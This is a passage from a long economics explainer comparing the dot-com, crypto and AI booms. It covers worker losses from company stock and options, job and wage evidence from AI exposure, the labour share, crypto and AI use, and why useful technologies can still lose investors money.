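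The 2006 law did not cap how much of their pensions workers can hold in their employer's shares, so a worker who keeps 60% of her pension there can still lose 54% of it if the shares fall 90%. Fewer workers now hold that much. Company stock had fallen to 15% of 401(k) money by the end of 2004, CNN Money reports, and to about 5% by 2020.

### Tax on gains that disappeared

Technology companies also paid staff in stock options, which gave them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. An engineer with options to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each could pay $10,000 for shares worth $1 million when the market price was $100. Selling them at once would have made her $990,000 before tax, but many employees kept their shares, partly because the tax rate on the gain was lower after a year.

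A second set of tax rules, the alternative minimum tax, counted the $990,000 as income in the year she bought the shares, so she would owe about $270,000. If the price fell to $5 before the tax was due, her shares would be worth $50,000, less than a fifth of the bill. She could have avoided this charge by selling before the end of that calendar year, but not everyone knew the rule.

Ronald Speltz, who worked for the telecommunications company McLeodUSA, got a tax bill of more than $200,000 for 2000 in this way. His shares then became almost worthless. In 2005 a court held that the tax authority did not have to accept a smaller payment. In 2008 Congress cancelled any such debts that were still unpaid.

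### Jobs and wages after the dot-com crash

Official payroll figures show how many jobs disappeared in the industries at the centre of the boom:

| Industry | Employees at the peak (yearly average) | Employees in 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics manufacturing | 1.82 million (2000) | 1.36 million | −25% |
| Telecommunications | 1.42 million (2001) | 1.17 million | −18% |
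| Computer systems design | 1.30 million (2001) | 1.12 million | −14% |

Together, the three industries lost nearly 900,000 jobs, while total American employment fell by little more than 1% from 2001 to 2003. The crash did not cause all these losses, since some manufacturing was moving abroad anyway. By 2007 computer systems design had more employees than at its earlier peak, but telecommunications kept shrinking.

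Workers who kept their jobs could also end up earning less. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2021) tracks skilled people who started work in the late 1990s, using French records that link employees to their employers. About a third of them joined the information and communication technology sector. They earned 5% more at first than similar people who started in other sectors, but 6% less after fifteen years.

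Hombert and Matray conclude that workers recruited during the boom learned skills that soon went out of date. The gap was largest in scientific and technical occupations. Job losses in the crash and low demand for technology services did not explain it, and the pattern of wages did not fit the idea that a boom attracts weaker recruits. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings* (2019) offered only suggestive evidence that skills had become outdated. The latest version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), states the conclusion more firmly and adds that investors gave disproportionate funding to the firms whose workers' productivity later fell most.

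How much the technology recruits lose depends on how long the pay gap lasts. If the gap changed at a steady rate, they were ahead for almost seven years, and over the full fifteen years they lost less than a tenth of one year's pay in total. If they earned 6% less for another 25 years, they would lose a further one and a half years' pay.

### Crypto's employees and players

Crypto companies hired quickly and cut jobs soon after. Coinbase grew from 1,250 employees at the start of 2021 to nearly 5,000 in spring 2022. In June 2022 it withdrew job offers that people had already accepted and then dismissed 18% of its staff, about 1,100 people. By then its shares had fallen more than 80% from their first-day close, so dismissed employees with share-based pay lost some of that pay as well as their jobs. The exchange Kraken cut another 1,100 jobs, 30% of its workforce, that November.

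Some people depended on crypto for a living but had no employer. In Axie Infinity, a game from the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis, players bred and battled cartoon creatures and earned a token called SLP, which they could sell for cash. The game spread in the Philippines during the pandemic, when many people had lost their usual work. A new player needed three creatures, which at times in 2021 cost about $1,000, more than three months' pay at Manila's minimum wage. Many players instead borrowed creatures from an owner and gave the owner a share of their winnings.

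Suppose a player won 100 SLP a day and kept 70 of them. In July 2021, when each was worth about 30 cents, she made $21 a day, roughly twice the daily minimum wage in Manila. By early February 2022 the price had fallen to about one cent, and she made 70 cents a day.

Players used SLP, the game's token, mainly to breed creatures, which they sold to newcomers, so their earnings came largely from what newcomers paid. When the game stopped growing fast enough, players kept producing tokens that few people wanted. Players who had borrowed creatures lost an income, and those who had bought them, sometimes with loans, lost their savings as well. The game had been a real help to some of these players in 2020 and 2021. There are no official statistics on how many people lost income or savings.

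### If AI companies fail

Employees of AI companies face the same concentrated risk as Enron's did, though more through share-based pay than through pensions. At a private company, their shares can become worthless even if the business sells for a large sum, because venture funds usually have the right to get their money back first. If the funds put $500 million into a start-up that later sells for $400 million, they can take the full $400 million.

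A founder can also leave without selling the company. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, the maker of an AI coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. For a weekend, most of the other 250 or so employees did not know whether their shares would be worth anything. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of the company and promised all of them a payout.

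Construction workers would lose their jobs if companies stopped building data centres. After Britain's railway mania, the number of people building railways fell from about 257,000 in May 1847 to about 59,000 in June 1850, according to parliamentary returns. Some of this fall would have happened without a crash, because construction work ends when a line is finished.

If AI succeeds, it may replace an office worker outside the industry, although the technology shares in her pension would probably rise. If she had $60,000 in an index fund, with 30% of it in the five largest technology companies, she would gain $18,000 if those shares doubled, which is less than four months' pay on a $60,000 salary.

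### If AI works: young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked at people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. Their employment had fallen 16% relative to that of young people in occupations less exposed to AI. In the August 2026 revision, whose data run to June 2026, the gap is 19%, which means there are 81 young people in these jobs for every 100 there would be if employment had kept pace with less exposed work.

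Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing the ones they already employ. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology companies or account for higher interest rates.

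The three economists call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI. It is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from one of those surveys, the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either.

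Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation's job count, but she isn't unemployed. She may still be worse off, because she earns less and misses the training a first professional job provides. The household survey also covers fewer young graduates than payroll records do, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

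Evidence from France agrees with the American payroll data. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and firms that used AI heavily had about as many employees as other firms.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

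Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In November they attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's number.

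Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, probably accounts for much of that jump. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies in November and 15,790 in Ohio. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The reduction is planned over several years, and the company may achieve part of it by not replacing people who leave.

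A company that hired too many people or lost customers may blame AI for its job cuts because it would rather tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argued in October that labour-market data did not support employers' explanations. Blumenfeld reports that announced cuts for all reasons were down 41% on the year before, and hiring plans were up 36%. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so the cuts attributed to AI this year are less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals.

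But the count may also be too low, because it leaves out small employers that announce nothing and jobs that companies decided never to advertise. If the payroll data are right, most of the harm so far has come from reduced hiring.

In a survey described in *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. YouGov ran the survey in summer 2026 for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. Across the American workforce, 3% would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts in Challenger's records since 2023. The survey is weak evidence of the true number, because 3% of the sample is only about 38 people and workers can't always know why they lost a job.

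### Workers who have gained

More workers in Dixon's survey reported gains than losses. About 6% had a kind of job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data to train it, and 9% thought AI had helped them get a promotion. These answers have the same weakness as those about lost jobs. The ADP records also show steady or rising employment in occupations where people mainly use AI to assist them, especially among experienced workers.

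There is less evidence on wages. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2025 that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more on average than other jobs in the same occupation. Employers may be paying for other abilities that people with AI skills tend to have, so learning to use AI won't necessarily raise a person's pay by that much. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours by the end of 2024, though AI has improved a great deal since then.

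The building boom has raised pay for some people who never use AI at work. Skillit, a hiring service for construction, calculated in 2025 that workers on American data centres earned about $81,800 a year, roughly 30% more than those on other projects. In South Korea, SK Hynix agreed in September 2025 to share a tenth of its operating profit with its staff, including factory workers. Based on the profits analysts then expected, this came to about 100 million won ($70,000) each.

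The largest gains have come from shares. Current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025. The 315 million shares that Anthropic's staff and directors could sell on the first day of trading were worth $31 billion at that day's closing price. Anyone who sold keeps the money even if the share price later crashes, while colleagues who kept all their shares still have their wages and savings tied to one company.

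These fortunes belong to a few thousand people, while tens of millions work in occupations that AI could affect. Averaging the two groups would hide both the fortunes and the losses. The strongest evidence of losses so far is for people at the start of their careers, who rarely have shares to sell.

### Employees' share of income

AI could also hold down wages without replacing anyone. If software can do an employee's work for $40,000 a year, she will find it hard to ask for $80,000, even if her employer would rather keep her. When this happens across an economy, income shifts from staff to company owners.

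American employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of gross domestic income by the third quarter of 2026, while company profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since 1929, when the official series begins. The share in 1929 was 49.5%, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025). On another official measure, which covers businesses, labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

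Most of the long decline happened before generative AI. Employees received 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026). Economists have several explanations:

- Trade unions have become weaker, and companies have moved well-paid factory work abroad, as GDN Online notes.
- A few very profitable companies, which spend less of their revenue on wages, have taken a larger part of the market.
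- Tax changes in 1986 led many business owners to take their income as profit instead of salary. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* attributes to this a third of the fall in the corporate sector between 1978 and 2017.

*The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) reports that employees' share of income normally falls while an economy recovers from a recession. The fall since the pandemic looked much like earlier ones. It happened within industries, rather than because business moved to industries where employees get a smaller share.

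That analysis compared industries only up to 2024, so it can't rule out a newer effect. The drop from 51.4% to 49.6% took one year, while the previous drop of 6.6 points took 45 years. Revisions to the statistics or normal swings in profits may explain part of the difference in speed. Even so, economists would expect a fall this fast if AI had begun to weaken employees' bargaining position, and it deserves more attention than the long decline.

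Employees' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. If an economy's income grows from $100 to $106 while employees' share drops from 51.4% to 49.6%, their pay still rises from $51.40 to $52.58, or 2.3%. But that pay would buy less than before with prices rising 3.8% a year, the October rate reported in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Workers who own stock get some of the extra profit back, but most households own little.

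## What crypto and generative AI are used for

People who think the AI boom is different from crypto usually say that people use AI. In steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Most people who bought crypto tokens hoped to sell them for more.
2. Their gains had to come from later buyers, so demand could disappear as soon as people stopped expecting the price to rise.
3. AI customers pay for a service that they use and can't resell.
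4. AI companies therefore have a source of income that doesn't depend on new buyers paying more for an asset.

The BIS economists found that crypto apps gained users after the price went up, which is good evidence for the first step. The third step is true of nearly every AI customer. But the argument is about AI services, and investors buy shares, which can be a bad purchase even when the service is good.

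### If the price could never rise

One way to separate use from speculation is to ask whether people would still pay if the price could never rise. If a savings account pays 4% a year, someone who keeps $1,000 in an asset with a fixed price gives up $40 of interest a year, so she will hold it only if using it is worth at least that much to her. A subscription can't be resold, so she will buy one only if using it is worth the full price to her.

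| Purchase | Yearly cost at a fixed price | Reasons to buy it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscription at $20 a month | $240 | Help with work, study or daily life |
| $1,000 of a dollar stablecoin | $40 | Sending money, or saving in dollars |
| One bitcoin at $40,907 | $1,636 | Payments, or keeping wealth out of a government's reach |
| $1,000 of a memecoin | $40 | Amusement |
| $1,000 of shares in an AI company | $40 | Dividends, if the company pays any |

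AI subscriptions pass this test, but memecoins almost certainly don't. Shares in a young AI company that pays no dividend would also fail, because their owners are waiting for a higher price or for dividends many years away. Stablecoins and bitcoin are harder to judge.

### How many people use AI, and what they pay

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). More than 100 million people and business accounts paid for it, or about one user in twelve. OpenAI had reported 50 million paying subscribers in February, but that figure left out business plans, so the number of subscribers has probably grown by less than the difference between the two figures.

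OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic, which sells mainly to companies, took in $17 billion. Nolan gives its revenue a year earlier as $1.4 billion. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue grew roughly fivefold in a year, though the total is approximate because they count revenue differently.

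This growth may not continue. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales extended over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months before, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the company's quarterly results were running nearly 20% below its own projections.

AI prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. People who hold a crypto token lose when its price falls, but AI customers welcome lower prices because they get the same service for less, which is a clear sign that they are buying it to use.

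Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, so revenue doesn't measure what they get from it. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to include such users in a 2025 estimate by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted about $98. AI companies could not charge that much, because people usually ask more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. But the answer suggests that many free users get something they value.

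People also tend to keep using AI after they have tried it. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers between June and August 2026 and found that 45% used AI for work at least once a month, while another 10% had tried it only once or twice. The online survey did not use a random sample, so it may overstate how many people use AI.

The service these people pay for has improved a great deal. AI agents can now complete programming jobs that would take a professional a full day, and in 2026 AI settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. But AI companies earn very little directly from proofs, and most customers want help with more ordinary work.

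### What experiments and surveys find

Studies have found large gains from generative AI on particular tasks. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 professionals to write short business documents. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems an hour, with beginners gaining the most.

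People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is out of date. That the programmers misjudged their own speed is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

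Companies report much smaller effects than the experiments do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their businesses over the past three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the companies used some form of AI, 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee, and more than 90% saw none on employment. (In an earlier abstract, Yotzov and colleagues gave both figures as "over 80%".)

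Some of the companies that saw no effect did not use AI. But even if every company that noticed a change used AI, about five in six AI users noticed no change. The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large fall to a large rise, and the economists gave each answer a number. On this rough scale, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% in three years. The executives expected it to add another 1.4% over the next three.

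These executives were unusually well placed to answer. Central banks helped recruit most of them. The American and British panels took part unpaid, and their past answers about sales and employment had closely matched official statistics. However, the survey is an imperfect measure of generative AI because it counted robots and image processing as AI, and only 41% of companies used AI to generate text.

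Scientists, by contrast, reported in September 2026 that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half said they used it every day (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Google, which sells AI, ran the study with its laboratory Google DeepMind and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The scientists estimated their own time savings, so the true figure may be lower.

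### How both surveys can be right

One explanation is that the two surveys covered different kinds of people. Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, while the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week. The benefits are very uneven among other workers too. In Lazer and colleagues' survey, 33% of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the 9% who saved eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

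In a hypothetical company with 100 employees, nine save eight hours a week, 24 save two hours and the rest save nothing. Together they save 120 hours out of 4,000, or 3% of their working time. If a third of that time goes into work that brings in more sales, sales per employee rise by 1%. An executive could easily miss a change that small, because sales vary by more than that for other reasons.

Saved time doesn't always lead to more output, even for people who save a lot of it. The scientists put most of their extra hours back into research, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. A biologist who used to have five ideas a month may now have ten, but her laboratory may still be able to test only two. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has been less help in the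 laboratory itself. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests.

The surveys also took place at different times. AI improved quickly during 2026, and companies were still adopting it when the executives answered. The proportion of the British companies using it had risen from 61% to 71% in less than a year. New technologies often take years to affect a company's sales, because managers have to reorganise work around them.

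### Paying to keep up

Some customers may pay for AI mainly because their competitors have it. BizPac Review (2026) reports that almost 60% of 1,907 scientists polled by the journal *Nature* believed they would fall behind without AI tools. Yet only 23% thought AI was having a good effect on science, and 31% thought it was doing harm.

A scientist who writes grant applications faster may win more money, but if all her rivals do the same, the number of grants doesn't change. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) describes an analysis of 42 million scientific papers that raises a similar concern. Researchers who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI may also have narrowed the range of questions that scientists studied. The analysis covers older kinds of AI as well as chatbots.

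Workers don't always keep the time they save. Where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer now expected more from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Employers may well be getting good value for money, but an employee who saves five hours and is given five hours of extra work gains little.

Many companies are less satisfied with AI than they hoped to be. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain presented this as a disappointment, and it may have been for companies that expected more. But a saving of even 5% would be large for most businesses, so the figure doesn't show that AI is useless to them.

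### The best case for crypto

Crypto's supporters have a better case than the price charts suggest, mainly because of stablecoins. Their price is fixed, so nobody buys them hoping that it will rise. People held about $310 billion of them at the end of 2025. At an interest rate of 4%, they were giving up roughly $12 billion a year, much of which went to the companies that issued the coins. That lost interest is what holders paid for the service, although many were only keeping their money in stablecoins between bets on other tokens.

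Stablecoin transactions came to about $35 trillion in 2025, but most of this was trading, exchanges moving their own funds, and automated transfers. The consulting firm McKinsey and the data firm Artemis excluded these and estimated that people and businesses made about $390 billion of real payments. That was roughly 1% of the total and 0.02% of all payments in the world, but more than twice as much as in 2024.

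Payments between businesses made up more than half of the $390 billion. Wages and remittances, the money migrants send home, made up about $90 billion. The World Bank puts the average cost of sending $200 abroad at about 6.5%, or $13. If a stablecoin transfer costs $1 and the family pays 2% to turn the money into local cash, the total is $5. A family that receives $200 every month would save $96 a year.

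Stablecoins can also protect people's savings from inflation. Prices in Argentina rose 211% in 2023, so 100,000 pesos kept in cash all year could buy only what 32,000 pesos bought at the start. The government limited how many dollars people could buy through banks, but dollar stablecoins offered a way around the limit and kept most of their buying power. Such savers depend on the issuer having the dollars it claims to have. Those who chose TerraUSD for its high interest lost nearly everything.

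Bitcoin's supporters mostly present it as a store of value, like gold. Its supply can never exceed 21 million coins, so no government can reduce its value by creating more. Even after the crash of December 2026, a bitcoin cost more than twice as much as at its 2022 low. But its 68% fall in fourteen months makes it a poor place for savings that people may need at short notice.

The fixed-price test is inconclusive for a store of value, because anyone who holds such an asset relies on other people wanting it later. This is partly true of dollars too, but Americans need dollars to pay their taxes. Jewellers and electronics makers would buy some gold even if no investor wanted it. Bitcoin has no comparable source of demand unless people begin to use it for payments.

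### El Salvador's experiment

In September 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender, and the law required businesses to accept it. The government also launched an app, Chivo Wallet, that let people hold and send bitcoin and dollars without fees. Anyone who downloaded it got $30 of free bitcoin, worth almost four days' pay for a farm worker on the minimum wage, and drivers who paid with the app got cheaper petrol.

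Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten (2022), in *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?*, sent interviewers to 1,800 households in February 2022. They met people face to face because a phone or internet survey would have missed those without a phone or a connection. The results were poor for bitcoin:

- Just over half of adults had tried to download the app, mostly for the $30. Some 40% of the downloads took place in the first month, and there were almost none in 2022.
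- Only 20% of respondents went on using the app after they had spent the bonus, and most of them used it for dollars. Fewer than 10% kept making payments in bitcoin.
- Only 20% of businesses accepted bitcoin, despite the law, and 88% of those that made sales in it changed the money into dollars.

El Salvador's government had promised that bitcoin would help people without bank accounts and make remittances cheaper. But the people most likely to know about its bitcoin app were young, educated men with bank accounts, and digital wallets carried only 1.6% of remittances in February 2022. People who had not downloaded the app mostly said they preferred cash or did not trust it. NBER's *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender* reports that more than 60% of early downloaders made no further transactions after spending their free bitcoin.

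The survey is unusually good evidence because the government had removed the two most common excuses for bitcoin's failure as money. Shops had to accept it, and nobody had to pay fees. But the survey took place only five months after the launch, and El Salvador already used the US dollar, so its people didn't need to escape a weak currency. The survey shows that Salvadorans didn't want bitcoin for shopping, but not whether Argentines want stablecoins for saving. El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin in January 2025, after agreeing on a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

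### Is the contrast unfair to crypto?

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents in authoritarian countries, argued in *Check Your Financial Privilege* (2021) that most critics of bitcoin live in rich countries with sound money and working courts. People whose government can freeze their accounts or destroy their savings may see more use in it. Surveys of Americans would miss these people, but the BIS data on newcomers came from 95 countries, including poorer ones.

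Others say that crypto needs more time, as the internet did in 1995. This argument was more persuasive ten years ago. Bitcoin is almost 18 years old, while ChatGPT is four and has more than a billion users. The argument is more persuasive for stablecoins, which came later than bitcoin and are still growing quickly.

A better objection to the usual contrast is that it compares AI's product with crypto's investments. A fair comparison would match AI services with crypto services, and AI shares with tokens. Crypto services have real customers, but far fewer than AI services do. If stablecoin companies had earned 1% on every real payment in 2025, they would have made $3.9 billion that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion in a single quarter. Shares and tokens are more alike, since buyers of both often hope to resell at a higher price.

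### Three critics of AI, and the evidence since

AI services have a hundred million subscriptions and $27 billion in quarterly sales. Richard Murphy, a British accountant and political economist, argued in 2025 that AI and crypto both rest on fantasy. His claim doesn't fit these figures, but he has a better case about share prices. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue. Investors who pay that much are betting on profits that the company has never made, and they may be wrong.

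The software engineer and writer Molly White, a well-known critic of crypto, has documented hundreds of its frauds and failures. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (April 2024), she wrote that AI tools had helped her with proofreading and simple programming and were more useful than blockchains. She doubted that these modest benefits could justify the electricity use, the badly paid data labelling and the flood of low-quality text.

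The first half of her argument is out of date, since AI can now do far more than proofread, but the second half is still a good question. Customers decide whether a service is worth its price to them, and they have no reason to count the harm it does to anyone else, so revenue can't answer her objection.

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter about the technology industry. In *There Is No AI Revolution* (February 2025), he argued that few people used generative AI products other than ChatGPT, and that the companies selling generative AI were losing money and had no clear way to stop.

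Demand has been stronger than Zitron suggested. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times its level a year earlier. The evidence on losses differs between Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as showing that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a third-quarter loss after $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. OpenAI is much closer to what Zitron described. It "remains far off from profitability", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

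Zitron's argument also points to a weakness in the fixed-price test. If a company spends $30 to provide a $20 subscription, its investors are paying a third of the cost. People who pay $20 might cancel at $35. So with AI, it also matters whether customers would still pay if the price had to rise. Anthropic's sales already cover nearly all its operating costs, which suggests that most of its customers are not heavily subsidized. OpenAI's customers may be, and so may most people who use ChatGPT for free.

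### Harms that revenue leaves out

Revenue also includes payments from people who use the technology to hurt others. If a criminal pays $20 for an AI subscription and uses it to steal $50,000, the AI company records the $20 as revenue but doesn't record the victim's loss. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call in which they used AI to imitate his colleagues' faces and voices.

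Customers can also pay for AI-assisted work that turns out to be wrong. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help write a report for the Australian government that contained invented references, and it refunded part of the fee. Someone outside the firm had found the mistakes without being paid to do so. The original fee still counted as revenue when Deloitte received it.

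Crypto has the same problem on a larger scale, because criminals value payments that no bank can reverse. Americans reported losing $9.3 billion to crimes involving crypto in 2024, according to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and many victims never report their losses. These transfers count as use, and some probably appear in estimates of real payments too, because analysts can't always tell from a blockchain whether money went to a relative or a swindler.

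Together, the two technologies also make fraud easier. The data firm Chainalysis found that crypto scams with links to sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much per operation in 2025 as those without. AI may not explain the whole difference, because larger gangs may be more likely to buy such tools. But scammers can use a chatbot to hold friendly conversations with hundreds of lonely people at once, and crypto lets them collect the victims' savings from another country. Of the $9.3 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto-related fraud in 2024, people over 60 lost about $2.8 billion.

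## Why a useful technology can still lose investors' money

For a few days in March 2000 Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was the most valuable company in the world, at about $550 billion. People who bought its shares were right that the internet and Cisco's business would grow. Its yearly revenue tripled over the next 25 years, from $19 billion to $57 billion, and it lost money in only one of those years. But they had paid about 200 times Cisco's yearly profit per share, and the share price did not pass its old peak until December 2025.

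Whether AI will repay its investors depends on three questions:

- Is the technology useful?
- Who keeps the gain, the companies that sell it or their customers?
- Was the price low enough for the companies' part of the gain to justify it?

The only mistake Cisco's shareholders made was paying too much for their shares. The people who financed railways and cable networks also faced competition, so most of the gain went to users.

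### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway at the end of 1845 and about 6,000 five years later. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that doing without railways would have cost England and Wales as much as a tenth of national income in 1865. Shareholders did much worse. The London and North Western, the largest company, paid a dividend of 10% of its shares' face value in 1846 and about half that in the early 1850s.

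Competition between rival lines was one reason railways could lose investors' money. The Great Northern opened a new route from London towards Yorkshire in 1850, and the next year it and its competitors cut the return excursion fare between Leeds and London to five shillings. The trip would have cost about 30 shillings at the usual third-class rate of a penny a mile. Mark Casson calculated in 2009 that a well-planned network could have given Britain much the same service in 1914 with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000.

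Railways, electricity grids and digital platforms cost a great deal to build but little to use once built. FA Magazine (2025) describes how competition then pushes prices towards the cost of serving one more customer, which is too low to repay the original investment. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on a cable between the same two cities, and each cable costs $1 million a year to run. To earn 10% a year over 20 years, each company needs about $12 million a year beyond its running costs. But if its cable is empty, it should accept a customer's offer of $2 million a year, because that more than covers the running costs and the $100 million is already spent. Its rival has the same reason to cut prices, so neither recovers its investment.

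The usual escape is a merger, a cartel or a regulated monopoly, which helps investors at the expense of users.

American telecommunications companies repeated the experience in the late 1990s. Many believed WorldCom's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, which over four years is a 16-fold increase instead of a 25,000-fold one. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each strand of glass. One widely quoted estimate from the early 2000s was that under 3% of American fibre was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, since digging the trench costs much more than laying extra strands in it, but there was clearly far too much capacity.

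Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the business, and the old shareholders got nothing. Because the new owner had paid so little, it could charge low prices and still make a profit. When YouTube started in 2005, its users could watch videos cheaply partly because earlier investors had lost their money.

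### How much of the gain innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the whole economy kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They captured about 7% of the gain at first, and that share shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

The formula for a growing dividend also works for a shrinking one. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society for ever. At a discount rate of 9%, its total value is $100 / 0.09 = $1,111. The innovator earns $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth

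$7 / (0.09 + 0.20) = $24

or 2.2% of the total.

This estimate doesn't mean that investors in new technology lose money on average. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, and he inferred them from economy-wide figures, which average out large differences between companies. A drug company with a patent keeps far more than 2.2%. But his estimate is a good reason to doubt a common argument for buying AI shares, that they must be worth trillions because AI will be. AI could add trillions of dollars a year to people's incomes while the companies that sell it earn ordinary profits.

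AI companies already face this kind of competition. Chinese laboratories let anyone download models that are only months behind the best American ones. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many business customers have tightened limits on their AI spending or begun using cheaper Chinese models for part of their work. One company had reportedly spent $500 million on Anthropic's models in one month. The best American models can still charge more, and few companies can afford to build a rival, so AI laboratories may keep more of the gain than the railways did.

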